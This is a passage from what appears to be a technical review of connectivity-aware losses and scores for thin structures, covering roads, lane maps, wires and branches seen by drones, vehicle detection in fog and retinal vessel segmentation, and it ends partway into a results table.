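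The network does not output a mask. For every pixel, it predicts the distance to the nearest road centerline, capped at 20 pixels, and a first loss term compares this distance map with the true one by squared error. On an intact road the distance is close to 0. For two background pixels $q$ and $r$ on opposite sides of a true road, the strength of their connection is

$$d(q,r)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\pi}\ \hat y(p)$$

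where $\hat y(p)$ is the predicted distance at pixel $p$, and $\pi$ runs over all paths from $q$ to $r$. If the road is intact, every path must cross a value near 0, so $d$ is near 0. If there is a gap in which the predicted distance never falls below 6, a path can pass through it, and $d$ is 6. The loss adds $d^2$, here 36, for each such pair. A second term works in the opposite way and penalises false roads that divide a single piece of land.

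When the loss is calculated over a whole image, all paths between two large areas pass through the same gap, so nearly the entire correction falls on one pixel and training becomes unstable. Oner and colleagues therefore calculated the loss in windows of 64 by 64 pixels. Using small windows also lets the loss cover dead ends, which often divide a window but not the whole image.

On the RoadTracer images, the new loss at its best weight raised APLS from 66.3% to 75.8%. At ten times that weight, APLS fell to 72.3%, and the network drew roads where the image showed none. The loss makes the network more likely to connect road segments but, like the weighted errors discussed earlier, it cannot add information about whether a hidden road exists.

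*CAPE* (Esmaeilzadeh, Garaaghaji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss that is closer to APLS. The method also starts from a network trained with MSE on distance maps. During training, the program picks two connected nodes of the true graph and finds the route between them. It then searches the predicted distance map, within a corridor around that route, for the path between the same two places with the smallest sum of squared distances. The loss adds this sum to the MSE.

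On an intact road, the penalty is near 0. Suppose the predicted distance rises from 1 to 5 across the first half of a 10-pixel gap and falls back to 1 across the second half. The penalty is then $2(1+4+9+16+25)=110$. For a 20-pixel gap with values up to 10, it is 770, so doubling the gap makes the penalty seven times as large. Without the corridor, the path with the lowest penalty could detour around the gap, because many road networks contain loops.

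The paper describes the loss as penalising false connections too, but only the MSE term discourages them. The path term covers only routes that exist in the true graph, so a network that predicted a distance of 0 everywhere would reduce that term to 0.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested CAPE on nerve cells and blood vessels, not on roads. The table shows both losses, each compared with the same type of network trained with MSE alone. "Pixel quality" is the overlap of predicted and true centerlines, with a tolerance of 5 pixels for the region-separation loss and 3 for CAPE. All values are percentages.

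| Added loss | Images | APLS, MSE alone | APLS, with added loss | Pixel quality, MSE alone | Pixel quality, with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region separation | City roads (RoadTracer) | 66.3 | 75.8 | 59.3 | 68.6 |
| Region separation | Rural roads in Asia (DeepGlobe) | 62.3 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 77.0 |
| Region separation | Drainage canals in Malaysia | 70.9 | 76.3 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| CAPE | Nerve cells of a fly (CREMI) | 81.9 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
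| CAPE | Retinal blood vessels (DRIVE) | 68.2 | 80.2 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| CAPE | Mouse brain, three-dimensional | 83.9 | 89.8 | 93.2 | 94.4 |

The CAPE results fit the pattern of the broken road, since route scores improved by 6 to 12 points while pixel quality hardly changed. With the region-separation loss, pixel quality also rose by 4 to 9 points, probably because this loss recovered whole stretches of missing road as well as closing small gaps. In those tests, a pixel score with some tolerance would also have favoured the better map.

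A different network design can improve results as much as a new loss. On the DeepGlobe images, a network that refines its output in several rounds reached an APLS of 75.2% with MSE alone, the same as the simpler network with the region-separation loss. Adding that loss to the iterative network raised its APLS to 77.1%.

CAPE's advantage also shrinks against stronger competitors. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested versions of the region-separation loss, and CAPE's APLS was only 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1 points higher. The test sets contained 42 microscope images, 7 retinal images and 4 brain volumes, and the published results don't include variation between training runs. A conference reviewer called the differences marginal and pointed out a false branch in a retinal image. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues replied by citing an APLS gain of about 13%, which matches the average relative improvement over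 MSE alone. The same calculation gives a gain of about 3% over the region-separation loss.

Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Widest-Path Reachability Fields for Connectivity-Preserving Slender Structure Segmentation* that pixel-wise losses spread their corrections evenly, although a road's connectivity depends on its weakest points, a few bottleneck pixels. Their loss directs the corrections to those pixels. Other researchers have used persistent homology to train neural networks that map roads, as in *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for More Effective Delineation*.

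### Lane maps for cars

A self-driving car needs more detail than a road map provides, including lane dividers, road edges and the permitted connections between lanes. These detailed maps are expensive, so some systems estimate them from the car's sensors as it drives. The output is a set of lines, each a sequence of points with a confidence value.

Developers usually score these lines with the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point on the predicted line to the nearest point on the true line, and vice versa. A predicted line counts as correct if this distance is below a threshold, often between 0.5 and 2 m. Average precision then summarises, over all confidence levels, how many predicted lines are correct and how many true ones the system found.

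*Beyond Chamfer Distance* (Bencheikh Lehocine, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) shows cases in which this method gives a perfect score of 1.0 to a visibly wrong map. In one, every line is 1 m from its true position, and the points of one line are in the wrong order, so connecting them produces a zigzag. The order of the points has no effect on the Chamfer distance. In another case, a real system missed part of the left road edge, but the road edges still scored 1.0. On the same map, the lane dividers got a very poor score, although some predicted dividers were acceptably close.

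In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so exactly following a map shifted by 1 m would put it over the line.

Bencheikh Lehocine and colleagues propose a score that matches points in order, adds a fixed penalty for each unmatched point, and accounts for the system's confidence. It ranked three existing systems in the same order as average precision did. Its main benefit was separating the causes of error, which showed that missed and invented lines contributed about 2 to 5.5 times as much as inaccurate positions. The score does not measure how lanes connect, so a map with an impossible turn could still score well.

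*MapDreamer* (Brandes, Crocoll and Burgard, 2026) predicts these connections explicitly, but from aerial images instead of a car's sensors. Its diffusion model outputs lanes together with the lanes that follow them or run beside them. The paper uses a version of TOPO that starts 10 m before a lane splits and follows the lanes for 50 m, so it tests the places where a wrong connection would cause a wrong turn. The F1 for lane positions was 0.64 on small tiles and 0.58 on large maps assembled from many tiles. The TOPO score fell much more, from 0.56 to 0.40. Where trees hid the road or markings were missing, the model left out some lanes and invented plausible connections between others.

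None of these experiments measured how a vehicle behaves with a faulty map. APLS comes closest, because it finds the shortest route on both maps, as a simple navigation program would. Van Etten also applied it to travel times, scoring 0.58 on small SpaceNet tiles, compared with 0.68 for distances. But SpaceNet's labels contain no turn restrictions, and a route score doesn't measure what a car would do at a junction that does not exist. The lane-map scores compare lines and short stretches of lane and involve no route planning.

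Testing that would require a planner. Researchers could run the same planner in a simulator on the true map and the predicted one, with the same start and destination, and count failed trips, illegal turns and departures from the lane. The predicted map might do better or worse than its route scores suggest. A car whose cameras detect a barrier can ignore a false link on its map, but a missing link may cause it to refuse a possible trip.

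## Drones and cars: wires, branches and vehicles in fog

A drone can crash if its depth image is missing a wire. Many small drones carry cameras but no lidar, which would add weight and cost, so a network must estimate the distance at every pixel from colour pictures or a patchy depth image. Both tasks are learned reconstruction, and researchers usually score them by average depth error.

Only one of the studies below flew a real drone. Another moved a robot arm along real branches, and the others scored simulated or recorded data without flying or driving anything.

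### Wires in the average depth error

A common score is the absolute relative error,

$$\mathrm{AbsRel}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|d_i-\hat d_i|}{d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the true distance at pixel $i$, $\hat d_i$ the estimated distance and $N$ the number of pixels. Suppose a wire 2 pixels wide crosses an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels from left to right. It covers 2,560 of 921,600 pixels, or 0.28%. The wire is 20 m away and everything behind it is 40 m away. If a network ignores the wire and gives its pixels the distance of the background, their relative error is 20/20, or 1. The table shows what this does to the average if the error is otherwise 0.10 everywhere.

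| Depth image | Error, whole image | Error, wire only |
|---|---|---|
| No unusual error | 0.1000 | 0.10 |
| A stretch of wire 100 pixels long is missing | 0.1002 | 0.17 |
| The whole wire is 17% too far away | 0.1002 | 0.17 |
| The whole wire is missing | 0.1025 | 1.00 |
| The background error is 0.11 instead of 0.10 | 0.1100 | 0.10 |

Losing the wire raises the overall error by 0.0025. A barely noticeable deterioration in the background costs four times as much.

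Averaging the error over only the wire's pixels reveals the missing wire but doesn't measure whether the wire is continuous. The second and third rows have the same scores, although one depth image has a hole in the wire and the other shows an unbroken wire slightly too far away. The formula also drops the sign of the error, so placing the wire at 10 m or 30 m gives the same error of 0.5, although only the 30 m estimate would let a drone fly too close.

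In *DDOS*, Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk (2023) introduced the wire-only error and a dataset of 34,000 frames from 340 simulated drone flights. The simulator provides the exact distance and object type at every pixel. They tested three networks that estimate depth from a single colour picture.

| Network | Whole image | Poles and signs | Wires and cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinsFormer | 0.265 | 0.216 | 0.945 |
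| SimIPU | 0.225 | 0.317 | 1.036 |
| DepthFormer | 0.136 | 0.229 | 0.998 |

DepthFormer's overall error was about half of BinsFormer's, yet its error on wires was slightly higher. All three networks failed on wires, with errors close to the 1 in the example. They did much better on poles and signs, so the problem is mainly with the thinnest objects.

Averaging over possible scenes, which produced the faint grey branch earlier, also puts an uncertain wire at the wrong distance. If a pixel has a 30% chance of lying on a wire 20 m away and a 70% chance of lying on background 40 m away, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 34 m, where there is nothing. Expected absolute error is lowest at 40 m, which leaves out the wire, as happened with the branch.

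*UCorr* (Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk, 2025) describes a later network by the same researchers, designed for wires. The network compares small patches of two successive frames from the drone's camera. Nearby objects move further between frames than distant ones, which helps the network estimate distance. It outputs a depth image (reconstruction) and a mask of the wires (segmentation). The table compares the network with a U-Net trained for both tasks on a slightly larger version of DDOS.

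| Score | U-Net | UCorr |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth error, whole image | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Mean absolute depth error, whole image | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Relative depth error, wires only | 0.606 | 0.564 |
| Share of true wire pixels found | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Share of predicted wire pixels that are correct | 21.9% | 24.7% |

Someone choosing by mean absolute error would pick the U-Net, which is worse on wires. But UCorr's advantage on wires is small, and its wire-only error of 0.564 is still large. For a wire 20 m away, the estimate would be off by about 11 m. The loss for the depth image gives wires no extra weight, which may partly explain the large error.

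The loss for the mask does weight wire pixels, counting each one 20 times as much as a background pixel. The formula for weighted errors given earlier implies that the best output exceeds 0.5 whenever the probability of a wire is above 1/21, or about 5%. This probably explains why three quarters of the predicted wire pixels are wrong. Many of the wrong pixels may lie beside a real wire, since a mask four times as wide as the wire would also be only 25% correct.

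The mask misses about 40% of the true wire pixels, but the scores do not show whether a wire ends early or has many small gaps. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk tested UCorr only on simulated images, because no real aerial images had labels for both wires and precise depth. They say the next step is to test it on a real drone.

### Scoring each wire as one object

Electricity companies check whether trees are growing too close to their wires, so they need to know where each wire runs. In *Robust Reconstruction of Power Lines from Incomplete Mobile and Aerial LiDAR Data*, Gaha, Abongo and colleagues (2026) therefore score whole wires instead of pixels. A predicted wire counts as correct if at least 70% of its points lie within 20 cm of a true wire, and each true wire can match only one prediction. If a program splits a wire in two, at least one piece counts as false. A predicted curve that jumps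 from one wire to its neighbour halfway along matches neither wire.

In aerial lidar data covering 382 km of power lines, one wire-detection method found 22,592 of 23,372 wires and produced 731 false ones. The scoring rule checks only the points on the predicted curve, so a predicted wire that stops short of the pole can still count as correct.

Neighbouring wires can be only 1 m apart, while trees leave gaps of up to 2.4 m in a single wire. A program that joins all pieces closer than some fixed distance therefore cannot both close these gaps and keep neighbouring wires separate. Gaha and colleagues shrink distances along the line and stretch those across it, then join pieces that fit the same curve. On 420 simulated wires, their method reached an F1 of 97.1% with an allowed misfit of 0.30 m. With 0.70 m, it joined neighbouring wires and F1 fell to 19.9%.

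Software first labels the lidar points that belong to wires, then reconstructs the wires by ordinary curve fitting rather than with a learned model. This works well because a wire between two poles hangs in a predictable curve, while branches follow no such simple rule. In three test spans, the program recovered every wire even with a single gap covering 65% of the span.

### Hidden branches and missing attachments

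A drone can push leaves aside, but not the branches behind them. In *Learning Occluded Branch Depth Maps in Forest Environments Using RGB-D Images*, Geckeler, Aucone and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich trained networks to estimate where these hidden branches are. The networks take a colour picture and a depth image of a tree and produce a new depth image that contains only the wooden parts, including those behind leaves.

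Geckeler and colleagues trained three variants of the U-Net on about 44,000 simulated images of nine tree species. A simulator can render the same tree with and without its leaves, which provides the true distance of a hidden branch for training and scoring. They evaluated the networks on the simulated images and demonstrated them on real images of broadleaf trees from Swiss forests and a tropical rainforest, but not in flight.

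The network predicts a distance at each pixel, so its output does not specify which pieces of wood belong to the same branch. If leaves hide the middle of a branch and the network omits 10 pixels there, the error averaged over all wooden pixels would barely change, but a planner might send the drone through the apparent opening. The camera also may not record enough to determine whether two visible stubs belong to one branch or two. Checking whether the output connects the pieces correctly would require comparing its connected components with those of the simulated tree.

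An earlier robot for pruning fruit trees did model which branch grows from which. *A real-time, hardware agnostic framework for close-up branch reconstruction using RGB data* (You, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that moved a colour camera along a main branch. A segmentation network labelled the branch pixels. A program fitted a curve through the middle of each branch and calculated the curve's 3D position from points tracked over eight frames. It attached a new side branch to the main branch only if the side branch's line, extended from its start, passed within 3 cm of the main branch's centerline.

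In the laboratory, the model placed the main branch on average 4 mm from its true position, and the robot found 81% of the side branches. In an apple orchard, the position error was 19.4 mm and the robot found 47%. A reader given only the orchard position error, which may sound acceptable for a branch several centimetres thick, would not know that the model lacked more than half of the side branches.

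The orchard results at two camera distances show how a position error can even improve while branches disappear.

| Camera distance | Position error of detected side branches | Side branches missed | False side branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 41.7 mm | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| 0.6 m | 31.1 mm | 59.7% | 24.8% |

The average position error includes only the side branches that the robot found, so it excludes any badly placed branch that drops out of the model. This could explain the lower error at 0.6 m, although the positions may also have been more accurate at that distance.

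Position errors also caused connection errors. In some scans, the program mixed in points from trees 30 to 40 cm further back, which pulled the main branch's curve out of place. Real side branches then failed the attachment test. The trials by You and colleagues covered only four orchard trees and evaluated the model of the tree rather than pruning quality.

### Flights through a Finnish forest

The one study with real flights is by Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Drone Navigation in Forest Environments Using Deep Learning*. Their drone repeats three steps 30 times a second:

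1. A stereo camera measures a depth image, usually with noise and gaps.
2. A network called an encoder compresses this image into 128 numbers.
3. A second network uses these numbers and the drone's motion to estimate the probability of a collision for each of 256 possible movements. The drone then carries out the safest one, or stops if all of them are too risky.

During training, a decoder turned the 128 numbers back into a depth image. The loss for this autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) was the MSE with extra weight on thin but important objects such as branches. The drone does not run the decoder in flight, because reconstruction is only used to train the encoder to keep information about branches in the 128 numbers.

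Del Col and colleagues first ran 180 simulated flights of about 30 m, in forests of three densities and at three speeds. The drone reached its goal in 167 of them, compared with 156 for an earlier system in the same forests. It did worst in the densest forest at the highest speed, where it completed 13 of 20 flights. A flight counted as successful even if the drone brushed against vegetation, as long as it could continue.

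An older version of the collision predictor, without the new autoencoder, failed in all 180 simulated flights. Del Col and colleagues take this as evidence of how much the improved perception matters. But the older version failed even in the sparsest forests, where the new system completed all 60 flights, so thin branches were probably not its only problem. The weighted loss was also not the only difference between the two systems, so the comparison does not show how much that loss contributed.

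The real flights took place without satellite navigation.

| Place | Flights | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small open field | 5 | 4 |
| Mixed forest, about 15 by 15 m | 5 | 5 |
| Dense spruce forest | 4 | 2 |

In the spruce forest, the drone reached goals 15 and 30 m away. On flights to goals 60 and 80 m away, it lost control after about 45 m and hit tree trunks. Del Col and colleagues attribute the crashes to errors in the drone's position estimate and the short time it had to react when it moved from open to dense forest, so these are not clear cases of a branch missing from a depth image.

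However, thin branches often went undetected because the stereo camera's depth data were too sparse and noisy. Del Col and colleagues suggest adding colour images, a small lidar or a network that first fills the gaps in the depth image.

Fourteen flights are too few for a reliable crash rate, and each outcome depended on the camera, both networks, the position estimate and the flight controls. Testing whether a lower pixel error makes flying safer would require flying the same routes with autoencoders that differ only in reconstruction error.

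### Vehicles in fog

Fog reduces contrast, and more so for distant objects. If $J$ is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $d$ the distance, the camera records

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ is larger in denser fog. Developers can remove the fog from the picture before a vehicle detector processes it, or train the detector on foggy pictures directly. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, compared both approaches on pictures from a driving simulator. Each scene exists in a clear version and with three densities of fog, in which drivers could see about 165, 100 or 50 m.

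Panwar and colleagues tested three ways of removing fog. The dark channel prior (DCP), a method from 2009, uses no training. It assumes that almost every small area of a clear picture contains something dark, and attributes missing darkness to fog. The other two methods are learned reconstruction. One is the neural network DehazeFormer-S in its original form, and the other is the same network after further training on the team's own pairs of foggy and clear pictures.

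The same detector, trained on clear pictures, then looked for cars, trucks and larger passenger vehicles such as vans in 7,188 test pictures at each fog density. The detection score is the average precision over these three classes. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. The detector scored 0.692 on clear pictures. Each cell below gives the values for light, moderate and dense fog.

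| Input to the detector | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy picture | 14.0 / 12.9 / 11.6 | 0.75 / 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.561 / 0.459 / 0.272 |
| DCP | 13.0 / 12.9 / 12.6 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.627 / 0.557 / 0.438 |
| DehazeFormer-S, original | 14.8 / 14.3 / 13.2 | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.585 / 0.501 / 0.327 |
| DehazeFormer-S, further trained | 26.4 / 25.5 / 22.8 | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.609 / 0.559 / 0.415 |

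DCP had the worst SSIM at every fog density, lower even than the untreated foggy images. Yet it gave the best detection score in light and dense fog and practically tied for first in moderate fog. The further-trained network had a PSNR 10 to 13 dB higher than DCP's but no overall advantage in detection.

The mismatch comes from DCP alone. Of the two versions of DehazeFormer-S, the one with higher PSNR and SSIM also led to better detection at every fog density. So PSNR and SSIM had some value, but they were unreliable for comparing different kinds of methods. DCP led to better detection of cars at all three fog densities, while the further-trained network was better for trucks in light and moderate fog and equally good in dense fog.

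Panwar and colleagues attribute the result to contrast. DCP changes the brightness and colours of the whole picture but makes the outlines that detectors rely on stand out. A picture can keep its contrast and still have a low PSNR. Suppose a car with a brightness of 0.3 covers 5% of a picture, and the road around it has a brightness of 0.5. One method makes everything darker by 0.2, which leaves the contrast between car and road at 0.2 but gives a PSNR of only 14 dB. Another method reproduces the road perfectly but shows the car at 0.46. Its PSNR is 29 dB, although only a fifth of the contrast is left. The explanation fits the results, but Panwar and colleagues did not test it separately, for instance by raising the contrast of the network's pictures.

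Fog also destroys information. In the densest fog tested, an object keeps 5% of its contrast at 50 m and about 0.25% at 100 m. At 100 m, a contrast of 0.2 shrinks to 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step in a 256-level image. A network that shows a clear outline of a car at that distance has mostly guessed the outline.

Training the detector directly on foggy images worked better than any fog removal, so reconstructing a clear image was unnecessary for this task. The fog-trained detector scored 0.693 in light fog, 0.716 in moderate fog and 0.647 in dense fog. The method with the highest PSNR still missed many vehicles that this detector found. All of these results come from simulated images, and none of the detectors was used in a moving car.

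FogDrive therefore provides evidence that pixel scores can be a poor guide to how useful an image is for detecting vehicles, but not evidence about topology. The detection score depends on the position, size and class of a box, not on whether the outline inside it is closed or a lane marking beside it is unbroken. Missed cars, like missed lesions, can be counted without using topology. The mismatch between pixel and detection scores probably comes from brightness and contrast, which can change without breaking or joining anything in the image.

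## Retinal vessels: losses and scores based on centerlines

A photograph of the retina shows arteries and veins spreading out from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Researchers have linked the width, curvature and branching of these vessels to high blood pressure, kidney disease and stroke. Measuring them by hand takes too long for large studies, so a neural network labels the vessel pixels, which is segmentation rather than reconstruction, and a program then measures the resulting mask.

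### From vessel mask to medical measurement

*retinalysis-vascx* (Vargas-Quiros, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) describes VascX, a program that measures arteries and veins separately. VascX thins each mask to its centerline, turns the centerline into a graph, and directs every edge away from the optic disc, so the graph records which vessel branches from which. The table lists four of its measurements and the errors that would follow from a faulty mask.

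| Measurement | Definition | Effect of a structural error |
|---|---|---|
| Tortuosity | Length of a vessel divided by the straight-line distance between its ends | A break splits one strongly curved vessel into two straighter ones |
| Branching angle | Angle between the two branches at a fork | A missing branch removes the fork, and a crossing mistaken for a fork adds a false one |
| Equivalent width | Combined width of the largest arteries or veins around the optic disc | A vein labelled as an artery drops out of one total and enters the other |
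| Vessel density | Share of the area covered by vessels | A short break changes almost nothing |

Suppose a vessel forms a half circle of radius $r$. Its length is $\pi r$ and its ends are $2r$ apart, so its tortuosity is $\pi/2$, or 1.57. A tiny break in the middle leaves two quarter circles, each $\pi r/2$ long with ends $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart, so each has a tortuosity of 1.11. A straight vessel has a tortuosity of 1, so the break removes about four fifths of the excess over a straight vessel.

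*Longitudinal assessment of the retinal phenotype in patients with Fabry disease* uses this ratio to follow patients with an inherited disorder. It includes only the three most tortuous vessels in each image, so an error in one of them would greatly affect the result. Automatic methods usually divide the whole tree into vessels and combine their values, as *Retinal vascular tortuosity assessment* describes, which reduces the effect of a single break.

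Many researchers also measure arteries and veins separately (e.g. Amir Hamzah, Wan Zaki and Ali, 2026, *An improved tortuosity measurement method combining curvature-based, breadth-first search and Euclidean distance*). If a network labels a stretch of artery as vein, the artery mask has a gap and the vein mask has a false segment. *VAFO-Loss* (2022) compared how such errors affect three measurements and selected vessel density and fractal dimension (a measure of the vessel pattern's complexity) as highly sensitive.

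*Fully Automated Artery-Vein ratio and vascular tortuosity measurement in retinal fundus images* (2023) reports that a completely traced vessel tree is a better input for telling arteries from veins, and suggests passing artery and vein labels along the tree. A false connection at a crossing could then give a vein an artery's label.

In *SLOctolyzer*, Burke, Gibbon and colleagues (2024) scanned both eyes of 60 pregnant women twice and measured the vessels in each scan. The equivalent width of the veins differed between the two scans by 10 micrometres on average. In one eye it differed by 87.5 micrometres, because the program had labelled an artery and a vein differently where they crossed near the edge of the image. One measure of tortuosity differed by 0.02 on average for veins, but by 0.096 in another eye, although the two vessel maps looked alike. Burke and colleagues think crossings had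 disconnected the vessels. These two eyes were the worst cases among the 120.

Vargas-Quiros and colleagues compared photographs of the same eye taken by different cameras during one visit. For arteries, tortuosity averaged over the whole image was among the most reproducible measurements, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94, so occasional breaks do not make it unreliable. Correlations for branching angles were only 0.68 to 0.72, which the researchers attribute to missing or mislabelled vessels.

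Vein measurements were less reproducible than artery measurements for tortuosity, width and branching angle, even though networks usually reach a higher Dice on veins. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues suggest that broken veins explain the difference in tortuosity, but they did not test this.

### Comparing centerlines instead of areas

Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, proposed a score that gives thin and thick vessels equal weight. Let $V_L$ be the true mask and $S_L$ its centerline, and let $V_P$ and $S_P$ be the predicted mask and its centerline. Then

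$$T_{\mathrm{prec}}=\frac{|S_P\cap V_L|}{|S_P|},\qquad T_{\mathrm{sens}}=\frac{|S_L\cap V_P|}{|S_L|},\qquad \mathrm{clDice}=\frac{2\,T_{\mathrm{prec}}\,T_{\mathrm{sens}}}{T_{\mathrm{prec}}+T_{\mathrm{sens}}}$$

clDice is the harmonic mean of $T_{\mathrm{prec}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{sens}}$. $T_{\mathrm{prec}}$ is the share of the predicted centerline inside the true mask, and it falls when the network predicts vessels that don't exist. $T_{\mathrm{sens}}$ is the share of the true centerline inside the predicted mask, and it falls when the network misses vessels.

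Suppose an image contains two vessels, both 100 pixels long, one of them 1 pixel wide and the other 10. The thin vessel has 100 pixels and the thick one has 1,000, so the thick vessel has ten times the weight in Dice. Dice is 0.95 if the network misses only the thin vessel and 0.17 if it misses only the thick one. clDice is 0.67 in either case because both centerlines have 100 pixels.

This makes clDice much better than Dice at revealing missing thin vessels, but not at revealing short breaks. The road in the earlier example is 256 pixels long and 4 pixels wide, and the predicted mask has a gap of 4 pixels. The mask contains 252 of the centerline pixels, so $T_{\mathrm{sens}}$ is 0.984. Its two pieces lie entirely inside the true road, so $T_{\mathrm{prec}}$ is 1. clDice is therefore 0.992, the same as Dice, which shows that a high clDice does not guarantee that a vessel or road is connected.

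Araújo, Cardoso and Oliveira (2021) object in *Topological Similarity Index and Loss Function for Blood Vessel Segmentation* that clDice penalises a break no more than a missing vessel end of the same length. They propose a score based on paths, broadly similar to APLS. It takes pairs of points joined by a path in one mask and checks whether the other mask contains that path. The score is the geometric mean of the results in both directions. In its strict version, a path counts only if the other mask contains every pixel of it.

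If the gap lies in the middle of the road, 15,750 of the 32,640 pairs of centerline pixels (48%) are still connected. Every path in the prediction also exists on the true road, so the score is $\sqrt{0.48\times 1}$, or 0.69. The table compares this gap with two other errors.

| Error on the road | Dice | clDice | Strict path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-pixel gap in the middle | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.69 |
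| Last 4 pixels missing | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.98 |
| Road 5 pixels wide instead of 4 | 0.889 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows what clDice does achieve, which is to ignore a small error in width.

### The topological guarantee

Shit and colleagues prove that two masks have the same topology, meaning the same connections and loops, if clDice is exactly 1 for both the structure and the background. The guarantee does not extend to lower scores, even one as high as 0.992.

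The background matters because clDice can miss errors away from the centerline. Suppose a network reproduces a wide vessel in a 3D scan perfectly, except for a thin tunnel through the vessel beside its centerline. The true centerline still lies inside the prediction, and the predicted centerline loops around the tunnel but stays inside the true vessel. clDice for the vessel is therefore 1, although the prediction contains a false loop. The score for the background is lower, because the centerline of the predicted background runs through the tunnel, where the true mask has vessel.

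The proof also assumes that the structure and the background each form one connected piece in both masks, and a prediction with a detached vessel violates this assumption. Shit and colleagues trained only on the structure's clDice, which they considered sufficient because vessels fill a small part of the image and contain no cavities. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the networks they trained.

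### A centerline that a network can learn from

Standard thinning programs either keep a pixel or delete it, so an ordinary centerline is as unsuitable for a loss as a finished mask. Shit and colleagues therefore compute a soft skeleton directly from the network's probabilities:

1. Replace each pixel by the lowest value in its neighbourhood, which peels a layer off every vessel. Then replace each pixel by the highest value in its neighbourhood, which adds the layer back. Vessels too thin to survive the peeling do not return.
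2. Subtract the result from the image. Only the parts that did not return remain, and the program adds them to the skeleton.
3. Peel one layer off the image and start again.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a vessel 3 pixels wide. The vessel remains after the first round, so the subtraction leaves nothing. One peeling narrows the vessel to 1 pixel, the next deletes it, and the subtraction leaves a line of 0.8 along its middle. If the network raises the probability to 0.9, the line's value also rises to 0.9. The number of rounds must be at least the radius of the widest vessel in pixels.

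The full loss combines both scores, computed from probabilities:

$$L=(1-\alpha)(1-\mathrm{Dice})+\alpha(1-\mathrm{clDice})$$

Shit and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5 on images of vessels, roads and nerve cells. Their five datasets included DRIVE, which has 40 retinal photographs with hand-labelled vessels. With one type of network and $\alpha=0.5$, clDice on DRIVE rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, while Dice fell from 78.2% to 77.8%. The average error in the number of components, counted in small patches, fell from 2.19 to 1.84. With $\alpha=0.2$, both Dice and the component error improved. On road images, a U-Net's component error fell from 0.49 to 0.31 with almost no change in Dice.

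These results made clDice a standard loss for thin structures. However, *Skeleton Recall Loss for Connectivity Conserving and Resource Efficient Segmentation* (Kirchhoff, Rokuss and colleagues, 2024) shows that its soft skeleton can be jagged and full of holes, especially in 3D. Computing the skeleton also slows training. Shit and colleagues measured less than 10% additional time, but Kirchhoff and colleagues measured 88% on average with nnU-Net, along with 52% more graphics memory. With 13 types of brain artery to distinguish, clDice exceeded the 40 GB of memory on their graphics card.

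### Four later methods

Skeleton Recall, the loss by Kirchhoff and colleagues, uses only the true centerline. A program thickens it by about 2 pixels on each side before training, and the loss rewards the network for covering it:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\hat y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 on the thickened centerline and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of a vessel. The network's output needs no thinning, so training takes only 8% more time and 2% more memory. However, a network that labelled the entire image as vessel would also reach the best possible $R$. Only the ordinary pixel loss, which Kirchhoff and colleagues add to $R$, discourages false vessels.

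Late in training, most of a centerline is already correct, so *ContextLoss* (Schacht, Greving and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight only to the errors. It finds the parts of the true centerline that the prediction misses and selects all vessel pixels closer to these parts than to the correctly predicted ones. For the road with the gap, these are roughly the 16 missing pixels. It finds false connections in the same way, by swapping the two masks. The researchers first train a network normally, then continue briefly with this loss, and finally delete any structure that the network did not already show before the second stage.

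Moon and Jang (2026) point out in *TRACE* that a vessel can stay connected without passing through its exact centerline. Their loss treats each centerline pixel in turn as removed and searches the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels for the easiest way to reconnect the neighbouring parts of the centerline. Like the loss by Zong and colleagues, it looks for the bottleneck.

Suppose a horizontal vessel is 3 pixels wide, and the network wrongly favours background with a strength of 5 at the centerline pixel, 1 at the pixel above and 3 at the pixel below. The pixels to the left and right are correct. The easiest reconnection runs through the pixel above, so the loss corrects that pixel as well as the centerline pixel. The search stays inside the true vessel, so this loss, like Skeleton Recall, does not directly penalise false connections. The ordinary pixel loss has to do that.

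Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TMAL*, change what the network predicts. For each pixel $p$, it estimates how strongly $p$ is connected to pixels $q$ one and two steps away in eight directions. The target is

$$a(p,q)=w(p)\,w(q),\qquad w(p)=\frac{d_{\max}-d(p)}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

where $d(p)$ is the distance from a vessel pixel to the nearest background, $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest such distances in the image, and $w$ is 0 in the background. If distances run from 1 to 5 pixels, every pixel of a very thin vessel has a weight of 1, while the middle of the widest vessel has a weight of 0. The network thus gets the strongest targets where vessels break most easily. To produce a mask, the program multiplies the estimates from $p$ to $q$ and from $q$ to $p$, takes the highest product over the eight directions, and applies a threshold of 0.5.

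### Fewer breaks, and their price

The table gives results for retinal photographs. Each row compares training that uses a method with similar training that does not. The error counts cannot be compared between rows because the networks, images and ways of counting differ.

| Method | Structural error counted | Error without | Error with | Dice without | Dice with |
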